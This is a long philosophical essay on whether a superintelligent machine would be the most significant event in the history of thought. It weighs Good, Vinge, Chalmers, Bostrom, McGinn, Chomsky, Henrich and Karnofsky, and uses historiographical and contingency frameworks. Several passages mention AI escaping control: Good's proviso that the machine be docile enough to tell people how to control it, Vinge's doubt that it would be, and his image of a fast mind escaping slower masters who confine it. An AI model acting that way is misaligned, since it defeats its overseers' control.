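# Would a machine smarter than humanity be the most significant event in the history of thought?

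## What the claim says and what would make an event significant

Superintelligence is the standard term for a hypothetical system that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all intellectual domains. Since the 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", a number of scientists and philosophers have held that building such a system would be the greatest event in human history. Their arguments cover wealth, war, disease and survival. A narrower form of the claim concerns only thought, meaning what there is to know, who or what discovers it, and how inquiry proceeds. Both forms concern how much such a machine would matter if somebody built it, so a person who expects nobody to build one for centuries can accept either.

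### Who has made the claim

The best-known statement of the claim is a 2014 article in The Independent, *Stephen Hawking*, by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. "Success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history," they wrote, and added that it might also be the last. They argued that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might achieve once machines magnify that intelligence. They also knew of no physical law that stops particles from being arranged to compute better than a brain does.

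Hawking later made the claim more cautiously. According to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he said at the launch of a research centre that success in creating AI "could be" the biggest event in the history of civilisation. On the same occasion he put the rise of AI on a par with the industrial revolution, which, read strictly, makes the two equally significant.

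Other versions of the claim name a different event. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, interviewed by Conn (2017) in *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History*, ranked the design of human-level AI first. An essay on Edge, a website of short pieces by scientists, ranked "machines that truly think" first, and the EA Forum's reference entry *Superintelligence* gives that place, "arguably", to agents much smarter than people. A machine as capable as one competent person would not necessarily change inquiry as much as a machine more capable than everyone. Many proponents treat the two as one event because they expect the second to follow soon after the first, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) did in *Superintelligence*.

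Bostrom's version also comes closest to a claim about thought. He wrote that every invention, philosophical idea and scientific theory so far has come from a human mind, and that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation.

### What counts as superintelligence

The usual definition, from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and quoted in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Greatly" excludes a machine that is only slightly better, and "virtually all" excludes a chess program, however strong. "Humans" is vaguer. It could mean a typical person, the best person in each field, or everyone together. Two other wordings compare the machine with individuals. In 2009 Bostrom compared it with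 "the best human brains", and his survey with Müller asked AI researchers and philosophers about a machine that surpasses "every human in most professions".

But people do most intellectual work collectively. They divide it up, check one another's results and store what survives in journals and libraries. A machine could outperform every individual physicist and still do less physics than the profession does. In a 2026 interview for CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Tegmark described a system, or a cluster of systems, "smarter than all of humanity together". He offered it as a case that "would certainly count", which is a sufficient condition, not a definition. But "smarter than humanity" does require that higher standard, which is being better at intellectual work than all people working together through their institutions. A machine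 that met it would be more than an extraordinary colleague, because inquiry could go on without human colleagues.

Bostrom distinguished three forms that superintelligence might take:

- **Speed superintelligence** does what a human mind does, only much faster. His example, which the reader's notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quote, is a software copy of a brain. At ten thousand times biological speed it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. (Eight hours times a million comes to a little over 900 years, so the figure is about right.)
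- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", in the wording of Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*. It does best on work that divides into parallel parts, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, and it improves as one adds members or organises them better. If a scientific community counts as a cognitive system, this form clears Tegmark's bar by definition.
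- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and, as Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, put it, "qualitatively much more intelligent". It can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot.

The difference between speed and quality matters a good deal for a claim about thought, because a fast human-like mind might find only what people would have found eventually, while a better mind might find things that people never would.

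No existing system meets the definition, although some people now claim otherwise. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had worked out with the company's model Claude. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk then declared that superintelligence had arrived, without identifying a model or giving evidence. Mathematicians were still scrutinising the proof when Raj (2026) wrote about it in *Superintelligence is arriving*. Even a correct proof would show mastery of only one domain, while the definition requires mastery of virtually all. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI still treated superintelligence as something to build or refrain from building in its statement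 of 30 November.

### Significance and hindsight

An event's rank depends partly on what happens after it. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued this in the 1960s with a thought experiment that *What did Danto show?* (2026) retells and criticises. Imagine an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens and writes it all down. In 1618 the Chronicler records that rebels in Prague threw some officials out of a window, but cannot record that the Thirty Years War has begun, because the thirty years are still in the future. The Chronicler records Isaac Newton's birth as just another birth. Danto called descriptions of an event that refer to later events "narrative sentences", and he thought that historians could not work without them.

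"The most significant event in the history of thought" is a narrative sentence whose truth depends on everything that anyone thinks afterwards. Contemporaries could not know whether it was true, either because the facts were not yet in, as with the length of the war, or because they lacked the concepts to recognise facts in plain view. *What did Danto show?* describes how Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley in 1831 and missed the scored rocks and moraines that glaciers had left all around them. Both reasons would apply to a superintelligence, and the lack of concepts might be the worse obstacle if the machine's chief results needed ideas that no onlooker had.

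This does not refute the claim, but it makes the claim a prediction that any event of this type would have consequences of a certain size. A prediction can have good grounds before the outcome is known, but it cannot have the standing of a historian's verdict. A good deal of writing on the subject uses historians' vocabulary and so presents the prediction as if it had that standing. *What did Danto show?* rates the practical importance of Danto's cases as negligible, because everybody already knows that an explanation must wait for the facts. That seems right for historians, who can wait, but not for people who want to prepare for an event, who must act before the facts are in.

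### Causal impact and value

Danto's argument leaves open which sequels count. The philosopher Guy Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, separates two answers. One counts causal impact: the more an event changes, the more important it is. Kahane defends the other, the "value impact" view, on which a thing's importance within some domain depends on how much difference it makes to the overall intrinsic value in that domain, compared with other things there. (Intrinsic value is the value that something has in itself and not as a means.)

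Kahane's test case is a device that lets people alter the orbits of lifeless planets in faraway galaxies. The device would have vast causal reach, but using it would make nothing better or worse, so Kahane argues that it would give humanity no importance worth having. Similarly, suppose a machine proves a trillion true theorems that bear on no question anybody has or ever will have. That would be far more theorems than mathematicians have proved in all of history, but on Kahane's view it would have little significance, unless knowing any truth is valuable in itself.

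Importance on this account is relative to a domain. A machine that people used only to run factories and armies could transform human history but add little to what anyone understands, so the broad claim could be true even if the claim about thought were false. Importance is also comparative. Ben Jonson would have been a more important Elizabethan writer if Shakespeare had died young, though Jonson's plays would have been no better. Something can also be important because it makes things worse. Kahane's list of important things includes Hitler, so calling superintelligence the most significant event in the history of thought does not imply that it would be good.

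### Whether it would have happened anyway

One can measure the difference that a thing makes by what it brings about, or by what the world would have lacked without it. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, turn the latter idea into a formula. Take some feature of the world, such as people's possession of a theory, and an event that helps to bring it about. Let V be the total value that the feature contributes and T the length of time it lasts. Let ΔV and ΔT be the changes that the event makes to V and T, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then:

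- Significance = ΔV / ΔT
- Persistence = T
- Contingency = ΔT / T

Multiplying the three gives ΔV, the value that the event adds:

ΔV = Significance × Persistence × Contingency

The paper gives a small example in which a feature contributes 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods when present. Without the event it would be present only in periods 2 and 3, and the event adds periods 1 and 4. Persistence is then 4. Contingency is 1/2, since half of the duration is due to the event. Significance is 9/2, the average value over the two added periods. The product is 9, which equals the sum of the values in the added periods, 1 and 8. In the formula, "significance" means only the value per unit of time. In the claim about superintelligence, it also has to cover how long the effect lasts and whether it would have come about anyway.

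The calculus shows how much depends on contingency. Newton worked it out in about 1666, and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz reached it independently about ten years later. By 2026 its persistence is 360 years, but if Leibniz would have succeeded without Newton, only ten of those years are due to Newton. The contingency of Newton's discovery is therefore 10/360, or just under 3 per cent. On the crude assumption that the calculus has been worth one unit of value a year, his discovery added only ten of the 360 units, even though the calculus has had an immense effect on physics and engineering that shows no sign of ending.

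Newton's discovery does not become more significant if the calculus lasts longer, either. Persistence times contingency equals ΔT, so if the calculus lasts another thousand years, persistence rises, contingency falls in proportion, and the product stays at ten years. Even ten years overstates his contribution, because hardly anyone else could use the method in that first decade. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* similarly holds that the value of discovering an idea depends partly on how much longer other people would have taken to find it.

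How contingent superintelligence would be depends on the comparison. If one company's failure would only mean that a rival builds the machine a year later, the company's success is about as contingent as Newton's. Contingency could be far higher if the comparison is with a world in which nobody ever builds one, which seems to be what proponents intend. Even then, if unaided human inquiry would reach the same results in a few thousand years, the machine has only brought them forward, as Newton did, though by much more. If people could never reach them, the machine accounts for the entire time the results last, and contingency equals 1. A speed superintelligence looks more like the first of these last two cases, and a quality superintelligence more like the second.

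MacAskill and colleagues offer this framework as a heuristic. It fits best when an event makes something valuable last longer, and less well when an event changes how valuable the thing is. For forecasts, they replace V and T with expected values, but they warn that multiplying the expected significance, persistence and contingency does not usually give the expected change in value. For example, if the machines with the largest effects were also the most likely to end human inquiry early, estimating each factor separately and multiplying the estimates would give a misleading total.

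### Three readings of the claim

"Most significant in the history of thought" can mean at least three things.

On the **content reading**, the most significant event is the one that most changes what is known, measured by adding up discoveries weighted by how much they matter. Raj reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, described a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as potentially the greatest intellectual accomplishment in human history, because it may be the most demanding problem people have ever set themselves. That ranks the proof by its difficulty, but a proof can be very hard and still change less of what is known than an easy observation that overturns a science.

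On the **knower reading**, the most significant event is the largest change in who or what does the knowing. A superintelligence could qualify before it had discovered anything important, because until then the leading thinkers on every subject had been human. It could qualify even if no person ever understood its results.

On the **dependence reading**, the most significant event is the change on which most later thought depends. If later thought depends on the machine, the machine on computing, and computing on mathematical notation, then later thought also depends on notation. The earliest link in such a chain therefore always supports at least as much later thought as any other link. Superintelligence can rank first on this reading only if one also considers contingency, meaning whether the later thought would have arrived by some other route had the link been missing.

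Five earlier changes are serious candidates for the most significant event in the history of thought. Language let people build on each other's ideas. Writing let an idea survive even when nobody remembered it. Print gave identical copies of a text to scholars who would never meet. Experimental science gave people a systematic way to find out which of their ideas were false. Computing moved some steps of reasoning from people to machines.

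A list for human history in general looks quite different. Conn names fire, agriculture, the industrial revolution and "possibly" computers and the Internet, so only computing is on both lists. The rivals do better on some readings than on others. Experimental science is strong on the content reading, since so much of what people now know came through it. Language is strong on the dependence reading, for the reason just given. Most of the five are weak on the knower reading, because humans still did the thinking after writing, print and experiment arrived. Language is the possible exception, if one believes that it turned apes into a new kind of thinker.

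### Are such rankings empty?

Some people think the question is pointless. The computer scientist Toby Walsh made a practical version of this complaint when Conn asked him about the Importance Principle, one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. It holds that advanced AI could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth, and that people should plan for it with "commensurate care and resources". Walsh replied that one could replace AI in the principle with any society-changing technology. It would be true of the steam engine, in some sense of social media, and perhaps of fire. If he is right, describing AI as a profound change in the history of life adds nothing to the advice to plan for it carefully.

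Philosophers of history have a more general reason for doubt. Kuukkanen explains in *Philosophy of History and Historiography* that explanations are selective. A physicist, a detective and a historian may each single out a different cause of the same event because each has a different question. The historian E. H. Carr imagined that Jones, driving drunk in a car with defective brakes, kills Robinson at a blind corner. Robinson was out only to buy cigarettes. He would have lived had he not smoked, but nobody hopes to reduce road deaths by discouraging smoking, so Carr did not count the cigarettes as a significant cause. On this account, significance depends on what the inquirer hopes to apply to other cases. The philosopher Paul Roth goes further and denies that historical narratives add up to a single universal history. If he is right, there is no single ranking of events that any event could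 top.

Northcott (2008) argues in *Weighted explanations in history* that several causes can each be responsible for most of the same effect. Language and superintelligence might then each be responsible for most of the thinking done after the machine arrives, in which case they would tie for most significant.

These objections are good ones against a ranking made without a stated question, but they are weaker once the question is stated. Northcott himself holds that some parts of such weightings are subjective and others objective, and Martin (1982) complained that merely calling them subjective does not settle in what sense or to what degree they are subjective, or whether the subjectivity can be reduced. The person asking can plausibly choose the domain, the reading and the comparison class, but whether Europe would have had the calculus without Newton does not depend on anyone's choice.

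A ranking could still help people decide what to attend to. On Kahane's view, part of what it means for something to be important is that it merits attention and concern in proportion to its importance. But rank alone is a crude guide. Yampolskiy told Conn that it is "impossible to over-prepare" for human-level AI, but no rank implies that. MacAskill and colleagues use their formula within a wider scheme, in which they also weigh how tractable a problem is and how much work other people are already doing on it. An event that ranked a close second to the origin of language would also deserve nearly as much preparation as one that ranked first. The assumptions behind a ranking are more useful than the rank itself. Anyone who places superintelligence above writing has to say which effect they mean, how long they expect it to last, and what humans would have managed without the machine, and evidence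 can bear on all of these.

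## The case that it would replace the thinker rather than the tools

Writing, print, experiment and computing gave people better ways to use the minds they already had. One argument for ranking superintelligence above all of them is that it would supply a better mind. Its usual parts fit together like this:

1. Every earlier advance in thought gave human minds better tools, media or methods, and left the minds much as they were.
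2. A superintelligence would be a new mind, able to use all those tools and to make others.
3. Every other advance in thought comes from some mind.
4. A change in the source of all advances outranks any single advance that comes from that source.
5. So a superintelligence would outrank every earlier advance in thought.

Step 3 restates Bostrom's remark that every invention, idea and theory so far has come from a human mind. Step 4 is weak as it stands. Suppose a harmless pill made everyone reason 1 per cent faster. It would change the source of all later advances, but after a thousand years it would have put people only about ten years ahead, and hardly anyone would rank it above writing. So the argument depends on how different the new mind would be from a human one.

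### Good's last invention

The expectation that machines would take over thinking is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", according to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012).

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described how machines might replace human thinkers. Engineers would start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought this would be most of the difficulty, because evolution took billions of years to produce the human baby and only about a million of those years involved human forms. He expected a machine baby to cost many times more than the lizard, but a baby Newton to cost only a small percentage more than an ordinary baby. Engineers would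 then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, far faster than any before it. Machines would tackle the hardest problems, and human scientists might have to accept a lesser role.

Good also considered what would follow if machine intelligence had a ceiling, though he thought it probably did not. Machines would then be "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information and for other jobs that need a huge memory and only modest intelligence. He thought even these machines would almost certainly transform research, but the main hope of an explosion in the sciences and arts would then lie in specially bred men and women of greater genius than any before. In either case, he expected the explosion to come from better minds, whether built or bred, rather than from better tools.

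Later writers mostly quote the shorter version that Good published three years afterwards in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine is therefore "the last invention that man need ever make".

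The sentence adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) includes the condition when he quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity*, while the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) ends his quotation just before it in *The Singularity*. The condition matters a great deal to whether people could safely give up inventing, but much less to whether the thinker would have changed, because a machine that ignored its makers could still be doing all the leading work. Vinge doubted that the machine would be docile, writing that it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison is loose, since rabbits did not design people, but it illustrates the argument's claim that the machine would conduct its own inquiry rather than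 be an instrument of anyone else's.

Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, which is a lower standard than being smarter than humanity. His dates were also wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine in the twentieth century. These errors are a reason to distrust his scale of costs from lizard to Newton, though they don't refute a claim about what such a machine would mean.

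### Running what-ifs in the head

Vinge defended the claim by comparing the machine's arrival with the rise of humankind. Animals can adapt to problems and even make inventions, he wrote, but often no faster than natural selection can work. Natural selection tests each variation in the world itself, by whether its bearers live or die. People can model the world internally and run "what-if's in our heads", such as imagining whether a branch will hold before stepping on it. Vinge thought this lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. He thought machines that ran such simulations much faster still would begin a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

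The two steps are less alike than he suggests. When imagination took over from natural selection, the method changed as well as the speed, because possibilities could be tested in the head instead of in the world. A machine that ran the same what-ifs as a person, only faster, would bring another gain in speed but no comparable change in method.

Vinge thought speed was the lesser part of superhuman intelligence. He called a human-like mind with a faster clock "weak superhumanity". To show how formidable even that would be, he asked readers to imagine themselves locked at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of their own time, they would surely find a way out. (He expected such a mind to burn out in a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks at that rate contain more than 57,000 years of thinking.) "Strong superhumanity" would be something more, though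 he admitted it was hard to say precisely what. As an illustration, he asked whether a dog's mind, greatly speeded up, would gain a single human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life, and clearly expected the answer to be no. He complained that many speculations about superintelligence assume the weak kind, and held that the best guesses come from thinking about the strong kind.

The example of the fast dog supports step 4, which the pill example could not do. If a dog could never learn geometry, however much time it had, then extra time cannot make up for a difference in the kind of mind. But the fast dog also lacks language, books and colleagues. A person who grew up without any of these might not discover much in a thousand years either, so the example does not show how much of the difference lies in the individual mind.

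Vinge also described routes, which he called "intelligence amplification", on which nobody could say when the thinker had changed. They included computer networks, better interfaces and teams of people with machines. He thought that in 1993 a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. If superintelligence arrived by such a route, tools would gradually become part of the thinker. Steps 1 and 2 would then describe the two ends of a long process, and there might be no single event to rank.

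### How far Chalmers goes

Chalmers, who developed Good's reasoning about successive machine generations into a formal argument, defines superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He says its arrival would be, in practical terms, "one of the most important events in the history of the planet", since it might cure all known diseases and end poverty, or might end the human race. He also considers it philosophically important because it raises hard questions about intelligence, value, consciousness and personal identity, and forces people to think about them.

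"One of the most important" is a weaker claim than "the most important". And much of the machine's philosophical importance comes from the prospect of building it. Philosophers can ask whether a copy of a person would be the same person even if nobody ever makes one, and Chalmers does so in his paper.

For this argument, Chalmers also measures intelligence wholly by outputs, which leaves open whether the machine would be a thinker at all. This lets him sidestep a dispute with philosophers such as John Searle and Ned Block, who have argued that a system could behave exactly as people do and yet lack a mind. He disagrees with them, but systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. That is enough for the content reading of the claim, which concerns how much becomes known. On the knower reading, a system with such outputs and no mind would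 be the best tool people had ever made, but it would not replace them as thinkers. Chalmers replies that a system that duplicated a brain's internal computational structure as well as its outputs would also duplicate the important internal aspects of mentality. This reply covers a software copy of a brain better than it covers a superintelligence of some quite different design.

### Truths closed to human minds

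The argument is much stronger if the machine could grasp some important truths that human minds cannot. No pill, library or extra millennium would then give people those truths. Anyone who knew them would owe that knowledge entirely to the machine, so its contingency would be 1 on the measure that MacAskill and colleagues propose.

The philosopher Colin McGinn defined cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. Something closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and something closed to a monkey may be open to a person. Electrons are real even though monkeys presumably cannot form the concept of one.

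A closed mind can still be puzzled by what it cannot understand. McGinn describes a creature whose ideas can only be copies of what it has perceived, as David Hume wrongly thought human ideas were. Such a creature could never form the concept of an atom, so it could never explain the things that we explain with atoms. But it might notice that something needed explaining, and it would then be permanently puzzled by the physical world. McGinn believes that people are in this position with consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must account for consciousness, but that people cannot grasp what that property is. Through introspection they are aware of their conscious states, but not of how those states depend on the brain.

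McGinn adds an argument from bats. People cannot form the concept of what it is like to find one's way by echoes, because they have no such experiences. A complete theory of how brains produce experience would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation, and anyone who understood the explanation would seem to grasp that experience too. If nobody can grasp it, the theory is presumably also out of reach. This argument is rather hasty, since a person born blind can learn a good deal about how colour vision works without being able to imagine red. McGinn calls the long history of failure on the problem "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

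In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) argues from biology that human understanding has limits. He had earlier distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which systematically elude them. He considers it a truism that mysteries exist. The genetic endowment that lets people grow arms and legs also prevents them from growing wings, and he expects it to allow some mental capacities and rule out others in the same way. Rats never learn to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however much they are trained, because they lack the concept. Mysteries are relative to an organism, so another creature might understand what people cannot. Chomsky also criticises the physicist David Deutsch, who denies that human understanding has such limits.

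Thomas Nagel agrees that some truths may be beyond human minds, but he is more hopeful about consciousness. In *Mind and Cosmos*, as quoted by The Marginalian (2012), he wrote that the truth may lie beyond our reach because of our "intrinsic cognitive limitations", and not just because inquiry is at an early stage. In an earlier book he compared ordinary adults with people who have the permanent mental age of a nine-year-old and will never grasp some truths. Ordinary adults might be in the same position relative to other beings. On consciousness, he described his view in *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem* as fairly close to McGinn's, "but without his pessimism".

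Vlerick and Boudry give a good reply to McGinn in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). They distinguish a theory that people cannot represent at all from one that they can represent but cannot make intuitive sense of, and they argue that McGinn's reasons support only the latter. Chomsky's history of physics includes an example of the second kind. Isaac Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, and nobody has made the idea less absurd. As Chomsky tells it, scientists lowered their aim from an intelligible world to intelligible theories about the world. He considers this a step of great significance in the history of thought, more so than people generally recognise. If he is right about what happened, people have already learned to work with truths that they find inconceivable, and they did it with mathematics, which is a tool.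 He also remarks that people can sometimes match the navigation of ants and bees by using instruments. Tools can therefore give people access to some of what seems closed to the unaided mind.

### Whether the machine would be open where people are closed

Even if some truths are closed to people, a machine might not be able to reach them either. Chomsky argues that whatever gives a mind its scope also gives it limits, and that should apply to a machine with a definite design as much as to an animal with a definite genome. The machine's limits would probably differ from ours, so it might know things that people never could and miss things that people find easy.

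McGinn's favourite example may be one of these. He holds that nobody can form the concept of an experience without having experiences of that kind, and he remarks that a creature without consciousness would not properly appreciate the mind–body problem. An unconscious superintelligence would then be worse placed than people are to solve it. An editor's note to Good's 1962 essay makes a similar point about clues. In some very hard fields, it suggests, human scientists might keep an advantage because they can draw on experiences that do not translate into machine language. (The field that the editor had in mind was psychical research.)

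Evidence for closed truths is also hard to find, because nobody can give an example of one. A truth that people can state and understand is not closed to them, and a problem they can state but have not solved may only be difficult. Rats give no sign of knowing that they lack the concept of prime numbers, and if people lack something equally basic, they may have no hint of it. So the case for the premise rests largely on the comparison with other animals.

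### What separates people from apes

In the usual comparison, the machine would be to people what people are to apes. Chimpanzees have never done physics, even slowly, although their brains are built much like ours and are about a third of the size. If a modest difference in brains had such an effect, a further difference might have another. The comparison is most persuasive if physics and everything else that sets people apart came from an increase in one general quantity, intelligence, since our common ancestor with chimpanzees.

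Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether humans evolved more general intelligence or a special talent for learning from others. They gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. Each participant took three to five hours, spread over several days. The physical tests covered space, quantity and causes, and a typical one involved tracking a hidden reward while the experimenter moved its container. The social tests covered communication, learning by watching, and working out what somebody was looking at or trying to do. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by about the same amount on both halves, whereas a special talent for learning from others should have put them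 ahead only on the social half.

| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Adding quantities | 64% | 69% | 61% |
| Judging the properties of tools | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to a cup to get a reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

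The children and the chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks. On the social tasks, the children scored about twice as high as either ape species. The gap was widest in learning by watching, which was tested by having the subject try a simple but not obvious problem after seeing a demonstrator solve it. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved specialised skills for acquiring what their group knows, and that the rest of human thinking develops through these skills as children grow up.

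The study has weak points. The most striking row rests on three trials per subject. Subjects could succeed by guessing on most of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, so it is unsafe to compare percentages across the two halves. The researchers also acknowledge that humans designed and ran all the tests, though they report that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no sign that it mattered whether the apes dealt with a human or another ape. They also offer a rival explanation. The children did better on the causal tasks that did not involve handling a tool, so the human speciality may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. That would be closer to a general gain in intelligence.

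The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were about two and a half. Their tie in physical reasoning therefore does not show how much of human adults' lead comes from culture and how much comes from brain growth after that age.

For the claim about superintelligence, I would not read the result as a simple refutation of the ape analogy.

The skills that set the children apart are still features of their minds, so a change of thinker did have enormous consequences. But this evidence suggests that those consequences came from a change in how well one mind learns from another. It gives little reason to expect that making each individual cleverer would have equally large consequences.

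### Human success as accumulated culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich goes further, beginning his explanation of human success in a set of lecture slides with "It's not our intelligence" (Henrich 2016). People depend on know-how that no individual could invent, and they have it because each generation copies the last one accurately and adds a little. Individuals without that inheritance do badly. According to the publisher's summary of *The Secret of Our Success* (Henrich 2018), people on their own in the wild often fail to find food, build shelter or avoid predators.

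Henrich and his colleague Michael Muthukrishna call a society whose members learn from one another a "collective brain". *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) argues that innovations emerge from these networks rather than from a talented few. If so, larger and better-connected populations should accumulate know-how faster. Harvard Magazine (2023) reports two of Henrich's examples. In Polynesia and Oceania, islands with more people had more sophisticated tools for fishing and foraging at sea. In Britain, innovation rose sharply after 1840, when the government let anyone post a letter for a penny. Neither example is an experiment, so other causes are possible. Populous islands may differ from small ones in other ways, and Britain was also building railways in the 1840s. But both examples are what one would expect if exchange matters as much as Henrich thinks.

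Henrich's view is hard to reconcile with step 1, which says that earlier advances left the mind much as it was. He lists wheels, springs, number systems and large vocabularies among the things that make people seem smart, and offers the Oksapmin of New Guinea, who count to 27, as a contrast. On this account, a person who has learned algebra has a better mind as well as a better tool. He also holds that culture has driven the genetic evolution of the human brain, so tools may already have changed the thinker.

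But culture cannot be the whole explanation. The apes that Herrmann and colleagues tested had grown up in close contact with human caretakers, and they still learned very little by watching. Only a certain kind of mind can learn from a culture. Henrich's evidence is therefore compatible with a change of thinker mattering a great deal, provided the new thinker is also good at learning from others.

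### Machines that copy what they learn

Machines might be extremely good at passing on what they learn. A human expert spends decades learning a subject and dies with most of that knowledge, whereas a program can pass an exact copy of what it has learned to another program. Good wrote in 1962 that human committees have to communicate through "the slow medium of speech", while machines could link up and act as one. If the links were tight enough, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate much faster than speech or writing allows, and even to copy and merge pieces of themselves. Henrich attributes human success to accurate copying and a large, well-connected population, and machines could have more of both. This would also help them meet the higher standard of outperforming all people working together.

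The reply is good, but a collective brain needs more than fast copying. A million copies of one program would tend to share its mistakes, so their agreement would be poor evidence that they were right. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, argue that groups think well when political, legal and scientific institutions shape how they handle information, and that without these a crowd can be a mindless mob. Machines would need something similar. Good expected them to work out their own methods of communication, but he also wondered whether a brain above a certain size might have problems of organisation that it could not overcome, as businesses and countries can.

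If the reply succeeds, it also changes which event should rank so high. Machines can be copied and can share what they learn even if none of them is cleverer than a good human researcher. A large population of competent machines, each knowing everything the others had learned, might transform inquiry well before anyone built a mind as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs.

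## The case that it would do centuries of research in years

Some proponents argue that more researchers would be enough, without a new kind of mind. Good researchers are scarce, but once a machine can do research as well as a good researcher, people can run as many copies as they have computers for. If the number of researchers limits the pace of discovery, enough copies would make centuries' worth of discoveries within a few years, even if none of them had a thought that a person could not have had. This argument depends on how fast the research workforce could grow and how much more it would discover as it grew, not on whether any truths are beyond human understanding.

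### Copying the people who have ideas

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, put the argument at the centre of his *Most Important Century* series of essays. He began with people in *The Duplicator*, an essay about a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies anyone who walks into it. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the gene-editing method CRISPR, could run all the experiments she has no time for, and other copies could take up physics or computer science. Karnofsky thinks the Duplicator would be a more powerful technology than warp drives or teleporters, because minds produce the innovations that lead to everything else.

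He also expects the effect to reinforce itself. People have ideas that raise output, and higher output supports more people, who have more ideas. In his example, 100 people each produce one unit a year, and making a copy takes ten units, so the population grows by 10 per cent in the first year. Their ideas also make everyone 5 per cent more productive, so the population grows by 10.5 per cent in the second year, and the rate keeps rising.

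Something similar may have happened in the past. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) reports that the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the growth rate over the last million years was roughly proportional to the size of the population at the time. According to Karnofsky, the loop broke when richer people started having fewer children, and growth has been roughly constant since. The Duplicator would restore the loop because each copy would already be a trained adult.

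The realistic version of the Duplicator is software. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky calls it PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). PASTA could be any AI system, or group of systems, that can do everything people now do to speed up science and technology. He does not think it would need general intelligence. Some systems might write papers, others might check them for errors or originality, and "manager" systems might assign the work. Computers already help with research, but people still have to do part of it, and the number of people grows slowly.

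The case depends heavily on automating everything, because one step that still needed a person could hold up all the others. Karnofsky lists full automation among the weak points of his series and concedes that he could have said more about how complete it would have to be.

### How fast the workforce could grow

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. To estimate the growth of AI research effort, they multiply two trends. When they wrote, the cost of running a model at a given level of performance was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the number of AI researchers that people could run would grow 25-fold a year.

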